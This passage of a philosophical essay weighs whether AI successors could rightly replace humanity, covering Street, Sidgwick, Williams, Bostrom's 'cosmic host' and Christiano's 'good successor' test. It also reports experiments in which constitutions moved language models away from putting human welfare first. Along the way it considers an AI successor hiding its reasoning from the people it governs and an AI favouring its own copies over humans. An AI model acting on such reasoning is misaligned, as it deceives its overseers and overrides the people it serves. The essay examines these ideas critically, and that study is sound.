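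Street thinks selection worked on tendencies older and simpler than moral opinions, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks, and that these tendencies later shaped what people judged on reflection. She doesn't claim that people inherit the opinions themselves through their genes. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, males might often have felt that killing another male's offspring was called for. If they had been more like social insects, they might have valued their own lives only as a service to the community.

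Street argues that if natural selection shaped human values with no relation to the truth, the process was like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. The boat might arrive, but only by chance. A realist may reply that people can reflect on their values, just as sailors can use a compass. Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal. But people test a value judgement by comparing it with other value judgements, so if selection distorted nearly all of them, reflection is unreliable too.

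A realist who accepts the fourth step has to explain how knowing moral truths helped anybody survive. An animal that doesn't notice a fire may get burned, but it is much harder to say what would happen to an animal that overlooked an independent moral truth. Street explains parental concern more simply: ancestors who thought they should look after their children did so, and more of those children lived. This explanation works whether or not the belief is true. It also covers hostility to outsiders, which is widespread even though many people now believe it is unjustified.

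Street concludes that realism is false. On her view, nothing was valuable until living creatures began to value things. People can still be mistaken about what is valuable. A man who thinks less of outsiders, for example, is wrong if that opinion wouldn't hold up against the rest of his values.

Some realists answer that pain, at least, is bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Street asks what they mean by pain. After certain drugs or operations, some patients report that they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. Suppose another drug makes a patient enjoy it. If the sensation is still pain, it seems odd to insist that he has a reason to get rid of it. But if it stops being pain once he stops minding it, then minding it is part of what makes pain bad, so its badness depends on an attitude.

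This is a serious objection to realism about pain, but it doesn't make the badness of pain specific to humans. On Street's view, the badness depends on the attitude of the creature in pain, and that attitude is simple enough for a bear to have.

Knut Skarsaune also questions the dilemma itself in *Darwin and moral realism* (2011). If pain is bad, he argues, then evolution gave people a true belief when it made them think so. If pain isn't bad, people are badly mistaken about value, but they would be mistaken whatever evolution had done. Either way, he thinks, Street's argument gives realists nothing new to worry about. His reply shows that realism is consistent with evolution, but it doesn't establish which of the two possibilities is true.

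A successor couldn't settle the question by giving its own opinion. Street points out that a similar dilemma arises for any cause that has extensively shaped someone's values, as long as we can explain its influence well without appealing to moral truth. Engineers and training data would have shaped the successor's values, and we might be able to explain its training completely without appealing to moral truth either.

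### A belief that evolution would not have favoured

In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) accept much of Street's argument and try to use it to support Sidgwick. Sidgwick had ended his book in despair because reason seemed to support both universal benevolence (his axiom about the good of every individual) and egoism, the principle that each person should pursue only their own good. As Hauskeller (2015) explains, the two principles sometimes conflict, and we then can't determine by reason what to do. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolutionary considerations resolve this conflict in favor of benevolence.

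Evolution can easily explain why people favour themselves and their families, and why they care about partners who return favours and members of their own small group, which for our ancestors rarely had more than 200 people. We wouldn't expect it to produce equal concern for strangers who will never help in return, since people who act on such concern give up resources that their relatives could have used. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that people must have reached universal benevolence in some other way, probably by reasoning, much as they reached mathematical truths. The ability to reason helps people survive, but they may also use it to discover things that are no use for survival.

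If this is right, a machine or an octopus that could reason well enough should be able to discover the principle too. Darwin had raised a similar case, suggesting that if people had lived like bees, mothers would think it their duty to kill their fertile daughters. Sidgwick replied that this might cast doubt on particular rules of common morality, but not on a principle as abstract as benevolence.

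In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which borrows the earlier paper's title, Crisp (2025) argues that egoism is just as hard to explain by evolution. Selection should favour people who care about their relatives and are somewhat biased towards themselves. Asked whether he would die for his brother, the biologist J.B.S. Haldane said no, but he would for two brothers or eight cousins, whereas a strict egoist who didn't care about his family wouldn't die for any number of cousins.

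Singer and de Lazari-Radek grant that egoism isn't exactly what evolution would select, but reply that looking after oneself usually helps one's genes to spread, whereas sacrificing oneself for strangers usually does the opposite. The comparison seems right, but they call their own argument "persuasive but not decisive", and evolution may have contributed more to benevolence than they allow. Crisp had suggested that people might reach benevolence by extending an evolved concern for others. Andes (2019) also argues that benevolence is open to debunking, in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*.

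Crisp has nevertheless moved closer to de Lazari-Radek and Singer. He imagines visiting two planets. On one, rational beings throw away value for no reason. On the other, they willingly give up their own good for others and attach no importance to who benefits. He now doubts the rationality of the first planet's inhabitants more than that of the second's. Many people would probably agree, but the example assumes that the visitor can recognise value when someone throws it away. If the blindminds visited the first planet, they might see its inhabitants deleting old files to make room for a party and think that deleting the files was throwing away value.

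### Kahane and the badness of pain

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, criticizes the same gap much more forcefully. He accepts for the sake of argument that evolution can't explain belief in universal benevolence, but points out that the principle gives no guidance without an account of what is good for individuals. De Lazari-Radek and Singer want to say that pleasure is good and suffering bad. But hardly any belief has a more obvious evolutionary explanation than the belief that pain is bad, since animals that enjoyed being injured would have left few offspring.

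Kahane adds that evolution couldn't have selected for selfishness alone. A tendency to put oneself first helps a creature only if it also has some idea of what is good for it, such as eating and avoiding injury. So if selection explains why people favour themselves, it must also have given them beliefs about their own good. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can't easily use evolution to discredit the selfishness without also discrediting those beliefs.

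The beliefs that best survive evolutionary debunking are those least likely to have helped anyone reproduce. Kahane's examples include the view that the good life is ascetic contemplation of deep philosophical truths and the view that it is celibate communion with God. An impartial successor that trusted only such beliefs might fill the galaxy with beings who live in these ways and not care whether they were in pain.

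De Lazari-Radek and Singer had anticipated part of this problem. They answered that if evolution could explain away every theory of well-being, no theory would gain an advantage over its rivals, so none would be worse off than before. Kahane compares this to cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great. If they discover that they admire him only because somebody brainwashed them, they shouldn't go back to arguing about his best quality.

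In 2014 they gave a different answer, which Jaquet quotes in *Evolution and utilitarianism* (2018). They argued that people already want to avoid pain, so also believing that pain is bad would have given our ancestors no advantage, and evolution would not have selected for that belief. Jaquet replies that the belief may have grown out of the dislike of pain. If evolution gave people that dislike for reasons unconnected with moral truth, a belief that grew out of it is no more trustworthy than one evolution selected for directly.

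Kahane thinks his opponents must choose whether to remain realists. If they do, and they trust the evolutionary argument, they may keep impartiality but must give up the claim that pain is bad. If they give up realism, pain can be bad because creatures hate it, but then morality depends on people's attitudes, and most people's attitudes are far from impartial. He expects many people to prefer giving up realism.

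Jaquet proposes combining parts of Kahane's two options. The rule that everyone's good counts equally would be true whatever anyone thought, but what is good for a particular creature would depend on its own attitudes. This suits a successor better than either option alone, because it lets the good of a machine or an octopus depend on that creature's own attitudes. But the proposal still relies on the claim that reason discovers the equal-weight rule. And if what is good for a mind is getting what it wants, the proposal may face the same objection as the agency criterion, that a galaxy of simple minds with easily granted wishes would score highest.

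### Williams and the human prejudice

Bernard Williams, a British philosopher and critic of utilitarianism, thought people should stop looking for the point of view of the universe. In *The point of view of the universe*, Williams (2009) objects that Sidgwick's theory requires people to stand apart from the dispositions that make them who they are. A utilitarian mother can approve of loving her children because parental love generally has good results, but she doesn't love them for that reason, and it would be worrying if she did. Sidgwick also thought it might sometimes be best for the few who understood the theory to act on it secretly. An AI successor that accepted the theory might therefore have grounds for hiding its reasoning from the people it governed.

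Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice", published after his death, applies this distrust to the whole species. People once believed they mattered to the universe, because God had made it for them or because they stood at its centre. When they gave up this belief, many concluded that humans were insignificant. Williams thought they had kept half of the old mistake, because humans can be insignificant from the universe's point of view only if the universe has one. If it has none, things can be important or unimportant only to somebody, and humans are important to humans.

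Williams thought that people who give priority to human beings are usually saying that humans matter more to them, not that humans rank higher in the universe, so findings in astronomy wouldn't undermine their view. Similarly, a man who says that his daughter matters more to him than other children doesn't mean that she is a more important child, and he isn't surprised that the neighbours prefer their own.

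*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, gives the example of a human being trapped in a burning building. People want to help because someone human is inside, without first asking whether he is rational or has a sense of humour. On Williams's view, "he's a human being" is already the reason to help, so it isn't a problem that the Routleys found no trait to justify human privilege.

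Williams tests the view with a story about benevolent, fair-minded aliens who know a great deal about human history. They conclude that people will never lose their prejudices and that this part of the universe will not improve until somebody removes humanity. Some humans might study the aliens' reasoning, find no mistake in it and offer to help. Williams thinks the only question left to ask these people is "Which side are you on?"

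*Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), an essay on Speaking of Research, a site that defends animal experiments, asks the same question about hostile aliens. That case is much easier, since Sidgwick would also fight invaders who brought nothing but misery. Williams's aliens are more troubling because they may be right by Sidgwick's standard. They resemble a worthy successor more closely, although humans would have built the successor.

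### The comparison with racism

Singer answers that the same reasoning could excuse racism. If it is enough to say that humans matter more to us, a white racist can say that white people matter more to him. Mobs have asked "Which side are you on?" of people who hid their neighbours, and loyalty to a side was never a good reason to hand the neighbours over. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) defends Williams against Singer and the philosopher Julian Savulescu. Like Singer, Savulescu thinks Williams underestimates how much favouring humans resembles racism and sexism, and he objects that species membership is arbitrary.

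Williams tried to separate racism from a preference for humans. Racists, he thought, rarely offer skin colour alone as their reason. They say that the people they despise are stupid or dangerous, and others can show that this is false. Someone who runs into a burning building to save a human usually has no such theory to refute. This is a real difference, but a racist could drop all his false beliefs and simply say that he prefers his own kind. Williams's objection would then no longer apply to him, yet most people would still think he was wrong.

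Williams's defenders have a better reply if they put limits on partiality. A mother may save her own child from a fire before she saves another, but she may not take the other child's kidney because hers needs one. Racists have generally wanted to harm other groups for the benefit of their own, which is more like taking the kidney. By this standard, people could refuse to hand their future to a machine that would use it better, but they couldn't torture the machine for fun. The reply is plausible, but the limit needs a basis. If it binds people whatever they care about, then at least one standard doesn't depend on whose side anyone is on.

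### Taking humanity's side

In Vox, Sigal Samuel asks to whom a successor would be valuable. The question relies on much the same idea as Williams's essay, that whatever is important must be important to somebody. Samuel calls for a new humanism before the successionists win, and opens the article with Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, saying emphatically that he wants AI to be a tool for human flourishing.

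Older humanists often gave people a special place in creation, and critics could reply that no such place exists. A humanism based on Williams wouldn't need one. It would be anthropocentric in the human-benefit sense, and its defenders could say so openly. Vallor's claim that morality belongs to a shared form of life might help explain why humans begin from their own side. But this humanism depends on people caring about humanity, and its defenders have little to say to a successionist who has thought about the question and doesn't care about humanity.

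Nina Panickssery, who wrote the 2025 essay about the chimpanzees and the llamas, says she opposes successionism because she prefers her own kind. She accepts that it would be hard to justify a moral theory on which only biological humans could have value, but says her opposition doesn't depend on one. She compares her preference to the one she has for her relatives over strangers with similar traits. She wouldn't have her family killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She doesn't think other people should prefer her family to theirs, but she expects most of them to share her wish for human descendants, so they have good reason to cooperate in protecting it.

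Panickssery would accept very gradual improvement in people, provided each generation endorsed the next and gave rise to it. So having every quality she admires wouldn't be enough to give a machine the place of a grandchild.

One reader replied that he also has a hardwired desire to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to resist it. This shows that an inherited preference can be bad, but Panickssery doesn't have to defend every preference that evolution gave her. She can say she still endorses her love of her family after careful thought, and that few people would say the same of a desire for revenge. Street's constructivism would treat the two preferences differently for much the same reason.

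Another reader raised an objection that is harder to answer, suggesting that most people, after enough reflection, might come to see having an unenhanced child as a form of abuse. Panickssery could still want such children, but she could no longer appeal to what most people want. A single successionist raises a similar problem today. If he loses his attachment to humanity after examining it, Panickssery has no reason, on Street's view, to call him mistaken, though she can still oppose him politically.

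The same goes for minds that aren't human. If the aliens in Williams's story weren't impartial and simply wanted the earth for their own young, they could answer "Which side are you on?" as confidently as people can. An AI might likewise prefer its own copies to human beings, however kind the humans were, and explain that it feels about them as people feel about family. On Williams's view, people would have every reason to fight it. But any error they accused it of would be one they were making too.

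Sidgwick's axiom does condemn that AI, at least if people would get more good out of the future than its copies would. But anyone who uses the axiom against a selfish machine must also accept that people should step aside for a machine that would do more good with the galaxy than they would.

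## Norms of other advanced minds as a ground for criteria

Even if the universe has no point of view, as Bernard Williams argues, it may contain many minds that do, some much older and cleverer than people. Someone who wanted a standard from outside the human species could ask what those minds would approve of. The philosopher Nick Bostrom recommends something close to this in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). He thinks people who build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, may be wrong to aim only at the welfare of humans and other life on Earth.

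### Who the host might be

Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever entity or group of entities has preferences and agreements that dominate at the scale of everything that exists. Its members might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, gods or, if we live in a simulation, whoever is running it.

He thinks a host probably exists because one could arise in several separate ways. Astronomical observations suggest that the universe is immensely large. If it is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Some physical theories also posit other universes. If we are in a simulation, somebody is running it, and many religions describe a being who would qualify as a host. Even if all of this is false, people may one day build superintelligences that become a host.

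These possibilities do make a host likely, but partly because the term covers so much. A god could reward or punish us, while a civilisation a trillion light years away could never find out that we exist. In a universe of scattered civilisations, perhaps nobody's preferences dominate. If the only host is one that people build, its norms can't give them an outside check on what to build.

The host may care about places it can't or won't control. Bostrom imagines parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could legally give the child a serum that would guarantee it, but they don't because they think this would be disrespectful. A host might likewise want humanity to choose well without forcing it to.

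### How strangers could come to share norms

Civilisations might arrive at similar values independently. Bostrom mentions the old idea that sufficiently enlightened individuals all come to want the same things, and the possibility that societies with AI advisers and the technology to redesign themselves drift towards the same norms. A third possibility is that AIs that depart from their makers' intentions nearly always go wrong in the same way, in which case the host would consist of AIs that share a mistake.

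Civilisations with different values could also coordinate. Those that meet can develop norms as neighbours do, and those that never meet might still cooperate by predicting one another. Suppose two civilisations that can't communicate must each decide whether to spend resources on something the other values. If both help, each gains 3. If neither helps, each gains 1. If only one helps, the helper gains 0 and the other gains 5. Each civilisation gains more by not helping, whatever the other does.

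But suppose the two reason so similarly that each can treat its own choice as evidence of the other's. If *p* is the probability that they choose alike, the expected gains are:

Helping: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p

Not helping: 1p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Helping is the better choice when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Supporters call this reasoning *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. Many philosophers reject it because one civilisation's choice doesn't cause the other's.

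Even if we accept this reasoning, it gives a civilisation grounds to cooperate only with others that make decisions much as it does. At *p* = 0.9, helping is worth 2.7 and not helping 1.4, but if the other civilisation's choice is unrelated, *p* is 0.5, and helping is worth 1.5 and not helping 3. Octopuses could be included if they reasoned in the right way, but the resulting norms would hold only among similar minds, not throughout the cosmos.

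### The good cosmic citizen

Bostrom compares building a superintelligence to raising a child who will have to live among other people. A good cosmic citizen would cooperate, contribute to the common good and respect the host's norms, while probably keeping some resources for its own purposes. It wouldn't insist on its own view of how much say each civilisation should have. The host might give each civilisation one vote, or one vote per joule of free energy, or more votes to the powerful, and Bostrom thinks people shouldn't demand that the cosmos adopt the scheme they find fairest.

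Bostrom doesn't propose that humanity die out. Human values may even suit the host, because they are fairly easy to satisfy. Most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, even though the expected number is the same. An AI that wanted as many galaxies as possible would suit the host less well. But he adds that it may be technically easier to build an AI with modest wants than one that fully shares human aims. People could then satisfy the host without getting what they wanted.

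### Why people should care what the host thinks

Bostrom gives three moral reasons to respect the host's norms and one prudential reason, which is that the host may affect us or things we care about. In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), he describes a worker whose junior manager answers to a senior manager. Only the junior manager can reward or punish the worker, but the worker still benefits from knowing what the senior manager wants.

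As a reason for humans to build a certain kind of successor, this argument is anthropocentric in the human-benefit sense, since its point is to keep people and their projects out of trouble. If humanity died out the day after the handover, most of the reason would disappear, although the successor might have a similar reason of its own. The argument's content doesn't depend on anything specific to humans, and any self-interested mind within the host's reach could accept it. But it supports obeying a cruel host as much as a kind one, however strongly people object, so although it is a guide to safety, it is a poor guide to worth.

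The first moral reason is *derivative*. We may owe the host the deference that people already owe one another. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment asks to keep the window open, a strong passenger shouldn't shut it just because he can. Guests should follow the rules of a house even if the rules seem odd, and new immigrants should obey even mildly harmful laws. This deference would benefit the host's members, not us. These examples come from human social life. A solitary octopus might never think of hospitality, but it could still understand that other beings have wishes.

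The comparison is weaker in other respects. The passengers have asked for something, whereas nobody has heard from the host. A guest also chooses to visit, but humanity would be discovering that it had always lived in the host's domain. And deference has limits, since a guest shouldn't help his host beat a servant. Someone has to decide when a cosmic norm is bad enough to reject, and until the host makes contact, only human judgments are available.

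The *epistemic* reason assumes moral realism. If there are moral truths, members of the host have probably had longer than humans to find them and are probably far better at finding things out. Bostrom asks why our own species, with its peculiar evolution and troubled history, should be more reliable than the average member. This is the least anthropocentric of his reasons because it doesn't appeal to human benefit, applies equally to any mind that knows less than the host, and implies that people should defer to the host when they disagree with it.

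However, it assumes that being good at physics goes with being good at ethics. Having more judges helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong and their mistakes are at least partly independent. If 101 judges each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all repeat one teacher's answer, the figure is 60%. If each independent judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Street's Darwinian dilemma also applies to the members of the host, because something shaped their values too. If most of them are there because their ancestors were good at expanding, they may share a bias in favour of expansion.

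### Norms made by the strong

The third moral reason is *constitutive*. Morality may partly consist of cosmic norms, so respecting them would be part of being moral. This relies on Bostrom's theory in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, which identifies a society's moral norms with the patterns of praise and blame its members would show if they were slightly better informed and more consistent. Suppose villagers condemn whistling at night because they think it causes storms. They would stop if they learned the facts, so on this theory whistling isn't wrong even in that village.

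A community can be part of a larger one, as a family is part of a country. Bostrom suggests that the norms of such communities form a hierarchy, with the host's norms at the top as a "higher morality". A successor that followed the host's norms would be moral in the highest available sense, even though humans had almost no say in them.

Since powerful individuals have more influence over norms, a critic can object that this theory lets power determine morality. Bostrom raises this objection himself and replies that norms protecting the weak can arise anyway, for example when one elite faction makes a deal with the public to defeat another, or when powerful people happen to be compassionate. Both have happened on Earth. But elites have usually needed the public for something, such as taxes or soldiers, and a host might need nothing from us. Our protection would then depend on compassion, which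 may not be common among advanced minds elsewhere.

His account of human morality makes this worse. He suggests that our norms give weight to suffering largely because conscious selves, who hate to suffer, do so much to shape them. If the host consisted of blindminds, which feel nothing, its norms might include nothing about pain.

Bostrom also has a reply from the philosophy of language. "Water" refers to H₂O even when we talk about an imaginary world whose people use the word for some other liquid. "Wrong" may work the same way. If history had produced a society with the norm that might makes right, its members could truthfully say "might makes right" in their own language, but oppressing the weak would still be wrong in our sense.

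This protects ordinary morality from a brutal host, but it also undermines the constitutive reason. If our usage fixes what "wrong" means, no host can make brutality or gentleness right. If the host's norms settle what is right, a brutal host would make brutality right. Bostrom could answer that our moral words already refer to more than local rules, because people accused of breaking a rule sometimes appeal to a higher one. But a jury would probably reject an appeal to the norms of another galaxy, and Bostrom himself says that appeals to a higher rule usually fail if they need more than a short chain of reflection.

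The essay *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) distinguishes norms from domination. Norms last because several parties expect one another to comply. Under domination, a rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it while giving up almost nothing. On this definition, the members of the host could have real norms among themselves that we would experience only as orders.

### Guessing what the host wants

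Bostrom concedes that unless the host contacts us, our only access to its moral opinions may be our own thinking about morality. He still finds it useful to imagine how a dispute would look to a disinterested observer, or what observers with a different evolutionary history would conclude. This is good advice. A woman who asks what a wise alien would say about her quarrel with her sister may well become fairer to her sister, though she has to come up with the alien's answers herself.

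In the earlier draft, Bostrom guesses that we should avoid harming things the host is likely to care about, help others where everyone can gain, and be modest, peaceful and industrious. He suggests that higher morality might even have a simple summary, such as "Loving kindness". The guess about modesty doesn't depend much on being human, because any newcomer among stronger neighbours has a reason to be modest. Loving kindness is harder to derive this way. Humans already admire this ideal, and a species whose young never needed care might not have thought of it.

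People could avoid guessing by building a successor to look for the host's norms and follow whatever it found. Bostrom favours keeping resources available until we hear from the host or know nearly as much as it does. But he points out that a later, better-informed humanity might be less willing to comply. People who don't know their position in the cosmos have a selfish reason to support rules that are fair to everyone, and they may lose that reason once they learn that their position is strong. And if the successor announced that the host wanted humanity's galaxies, people would have to take its word, as they would with Faggella's unrecognisable goods.

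### A ladder of assumptions

*What can we say about the cosmic host* sets out the assumptions that Bostrom's argument needs, each depending on the ones before:

1. Some form of rationality is a useful guide to how superintelligences and aliens behave.
2. At least some advanced civilisations can coordinate on a large scale, perhaps without contact.
3. They have stable preferences about the cosmos at large.
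4. Some of these preferences bind us morally, or we would be prudent to follow them.
5. A superintelligence could discover what they are.

The first may fail because behaviour can suit an environment without resembling human reasoning. Slime moulds and swarms do well in their environments, and dolphins are intelligent without having developed advanced technology. Aliens might be equally successful without having anything we would recognise as a moral argument.

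Distance is a problem for the second. Advanced minds at distant stars might take millennia to agree on a treaty, and each side could probably check what the other did only near their shared border. Cooperation without contact avoids these delays but requires the similarity described above.

The third assumes that advanced civilisations want to influence the universe. Some might hide for fear of attack. Others might sleep for billions of years until the universe cools and computing takes less energy, then wake and disagree with whatever the host had settled. The futurist John Smart has proposed that advanced civilisations turn inward and consider it wrong to contact others, because messages would make younger civilisations more alike. A host with that view might want us to ignore its opinions.

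Disagreement among civilisations also weakens the fourth assumption. If the host is a small part of all advanced life, it isn't clear why its preferences should bind us more than everyone else's. The fifth assumption is doubtful because reasoning alone may not reveal whether a host exists, and a superintelligence might need astronomical observations and a great deal of luck to find out.

Even if each of the five assumptions has an 80% chance of being true given the previous ones, the chance that all five hold is only about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. Bostrom thinks that even a small chance of cosmic cooperation working justifies some investment, such as rescuing a bumblebee that has strayed into the house. A small chance may justify such a small effort, but it is a much weaker reason to give up a galaxy.

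The essay also proposes a minimal set of such norms, under which any reflective, cooperative mind should keep accurate beliefs, give some weight to every moral patient, reduce extreme suffering first, cooperate with its peers and prefer reversible choices. Most of these norms could appeal to a non-human mind, although the priority on suffering assumes that some beings suffer. The essay then considers whether a future that obeyed all these norms would be worth living in, since a galaxy of cautious, truthful minds with little to do might satisfy them.

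### Asking language models

*ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, by the same writer as the essay, reports tests of whether current AI models could be steered towards the host. "ECL" stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, and "ASI" for artificial superintelligence. In these tests, a constitution is a statement of principles that a model reads before it answers.

The writer began with 37 clauses modeled on an early Anthropic constitution, and six AI delegates proposed amendments to every clause. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the project's website, lists the delegates as a Kantian, a consequentialist, a contractualist, a virtue ethicist, a follower of Japan's Kyoto School and a delegate for the cosmic host. The amendments were then merged into a constitution that gave the host either a 10% or a 90% probability of existing.

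Models then faced 30 dilemmas, which other language models had written using science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each dilemma, the tested models chose between helping humans, reducing suffering and siding with the host. Most went through the set three times. Without a constitution, the two versions of Claude Opus tested put the host first in 3% to 7% of cases, OpenAI's GPT models in 0% to 11%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 18%.

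The 90% constitution changed the first choices of three Claude models by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Model | Human welfare | Reducing suffering | Cosmic host |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | −18 | +15 | +4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | −14 | +5 | +10 |
| Opus 4.6 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

Opus 4.5 became much less focused on humans, but it shifted mostly towards reducing suffering. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception among the leading commercial models. The 90% constitution raised its share of choices for the host by 17 percentage points, to 35%, and the 10% constitution lowered it by 15 points. There were only 30 dilemmas, so 17 points is about five dilemmas and 3 points is about one, and the smaller changes may be due to chance.

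Another constitution left out aliens, simulations and human welfare, and called for policies that similar agents everywhere could adopt. It moved Gemini 3 Pro even further towards the host, by 25 points, which suggests that Gemini was responding to the reasoning and not just to cosmic vocabulary. But this constitution also dropped the rule that put preventing severe suffering first, and that rule had turned several models against the host in at least one dilemma.

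The models also discussed Bostrom's ideas at length. Claude Opus 4.1, assigned to defend the host against a critic, gave up soon after the twentieth turn. Gemini justified even its most cosmic proposals on the grounds that they would help our civilisation survive. The writer calls the pattern "anthropocentrism dressed in cosmic language". That description fits Claude's choices better than those of the GPT models, which didn't put humans first because they mostly favoured reducing suffering, including that of simulated strangers.

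The tests give some evidence that telling a model to respect the cosmos isn't enough to make it do so, at least for the models tested, which newer ones have since surpassed. They can't show that a mind that starts from a human perspective must keep it. Companies train their models to be helpful and harmless to people, and *Time to think about ASI constitutions* points out that Anthropic's early constitution was mainly about human welfare and essentially ignored animals and AI systems. A model may therefore side with humans because its makers trained it to.

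Even if every model had sided with the host, that wouldn't have shown that cosmic norms exist or that the models had found them. The models learned from human writing, which includes many stories about wise aliens, and the dilemmas came from the same kind of story. The writer acknowledges this circularity. A researcher would also have to know what the host wants before grading a model's answers about it.

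### Handing over to strangers

Even if we can't find out what other civilisations want, we could still treat them as we would like to be treated. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* revisits a 2018 post by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who used this idea to ask which AIs we should be glad to hand the universe to.

Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want. He calls an unaligned AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If an aligned future is worth 100 and extinction 0, a future under a good successor must be worth more than 90. He was very unsure how many unaligned AIs would qualify. He guessed roughly that the flourishing of unaligned AIs might recover a quarter of the value that people would lose by failing at alignment, but he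 thought further reflection could change that estimate to zero or to over 90%.

Christiano, too, separates the question of whether an AI deserves kindness from whether it should run the universe. He thinks an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of profit is as realistic a picture of AI as the common comparison to children. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* criticizes the opposite habit of dismissing all unaligned AIs because one pictures an AI that makes only paperclips.

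Christiano's main argument for handing control to some unaligned AIs draws on an analogy with aliens. He would be reluctant to let the people of Earth ruin the people of Alpha Centauri for Earth's benefit, even if the victims could never retaliate. An unaligned AI may be in a similar position, since we have power over it mainly because we got here first. Six years before Bostrom's draft, Christiano suggested that a "good cosmic citizen" might prefer handing control to an utterly alien AI over taking a serious risk of extinction.

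He develops this with a plan that he himself calls insane:

1. Simulate a planet until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours.
2. Test whether that civilisation would hand its own world to a simulated one rather than run a serious risk of extinction.
3. If it would, show it the real world and give it control.

If every civilisation did this, they would merely exchange worlds, and Christiano thinks that would be much better than each accepting a 10% risk of extinction. The test in the second step stops selfish civilisations from keeping their own world and collecting another. It also means running more simulations, about ten if only one civilisation in ten would pass. Even selfish people have some reason to cooperate, because they can't be sure they aren't inside somebody else's simulation. Being generous might get them out, provided the simulators can tell real generosity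 from pretence.

Christiano's test looks at how a civilisation treats strangers rather than what it enjoys or whether it resembles us. Octopuses could pass it, and they could see the point of it if they thought they might be on either side of the exchange, but a mind certain of its own strength would need to care about fairness for its own sake. The plan benefits the simulated civilisation directly, but it might also benefit people like us elsewhere, so it is partly a bargain for human benefit. Christiano also leaves the final verdict with humans for as long as possible. He would much rather build an aligned AI, because that lets people go on thinking before they make an irreversible choice, and he treats a good successor as a fallback if alignment proves too difficult.

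One of Christiano's readers objected that anyone who would welcome such a civilisation must expect it to share some of our values, so it would be aligned. This is close to the charge that every worthy successor serves humans. But Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what we want, and a good successor could share our sense of fairness and still refuse everything we asked of it.

A reader of the later essay worried that even a rule to consider the interests of all sentient beings might be too anthropocentric. Christiano's test doesn't require sentience. The blindminds could pass it, since a mind can keep a bargain without feeling anything. Someone who shares Martin Rees's view of zombies would have to decide whether fairness to strangers is a good enough reason to leave the galaxy to the blindminds.
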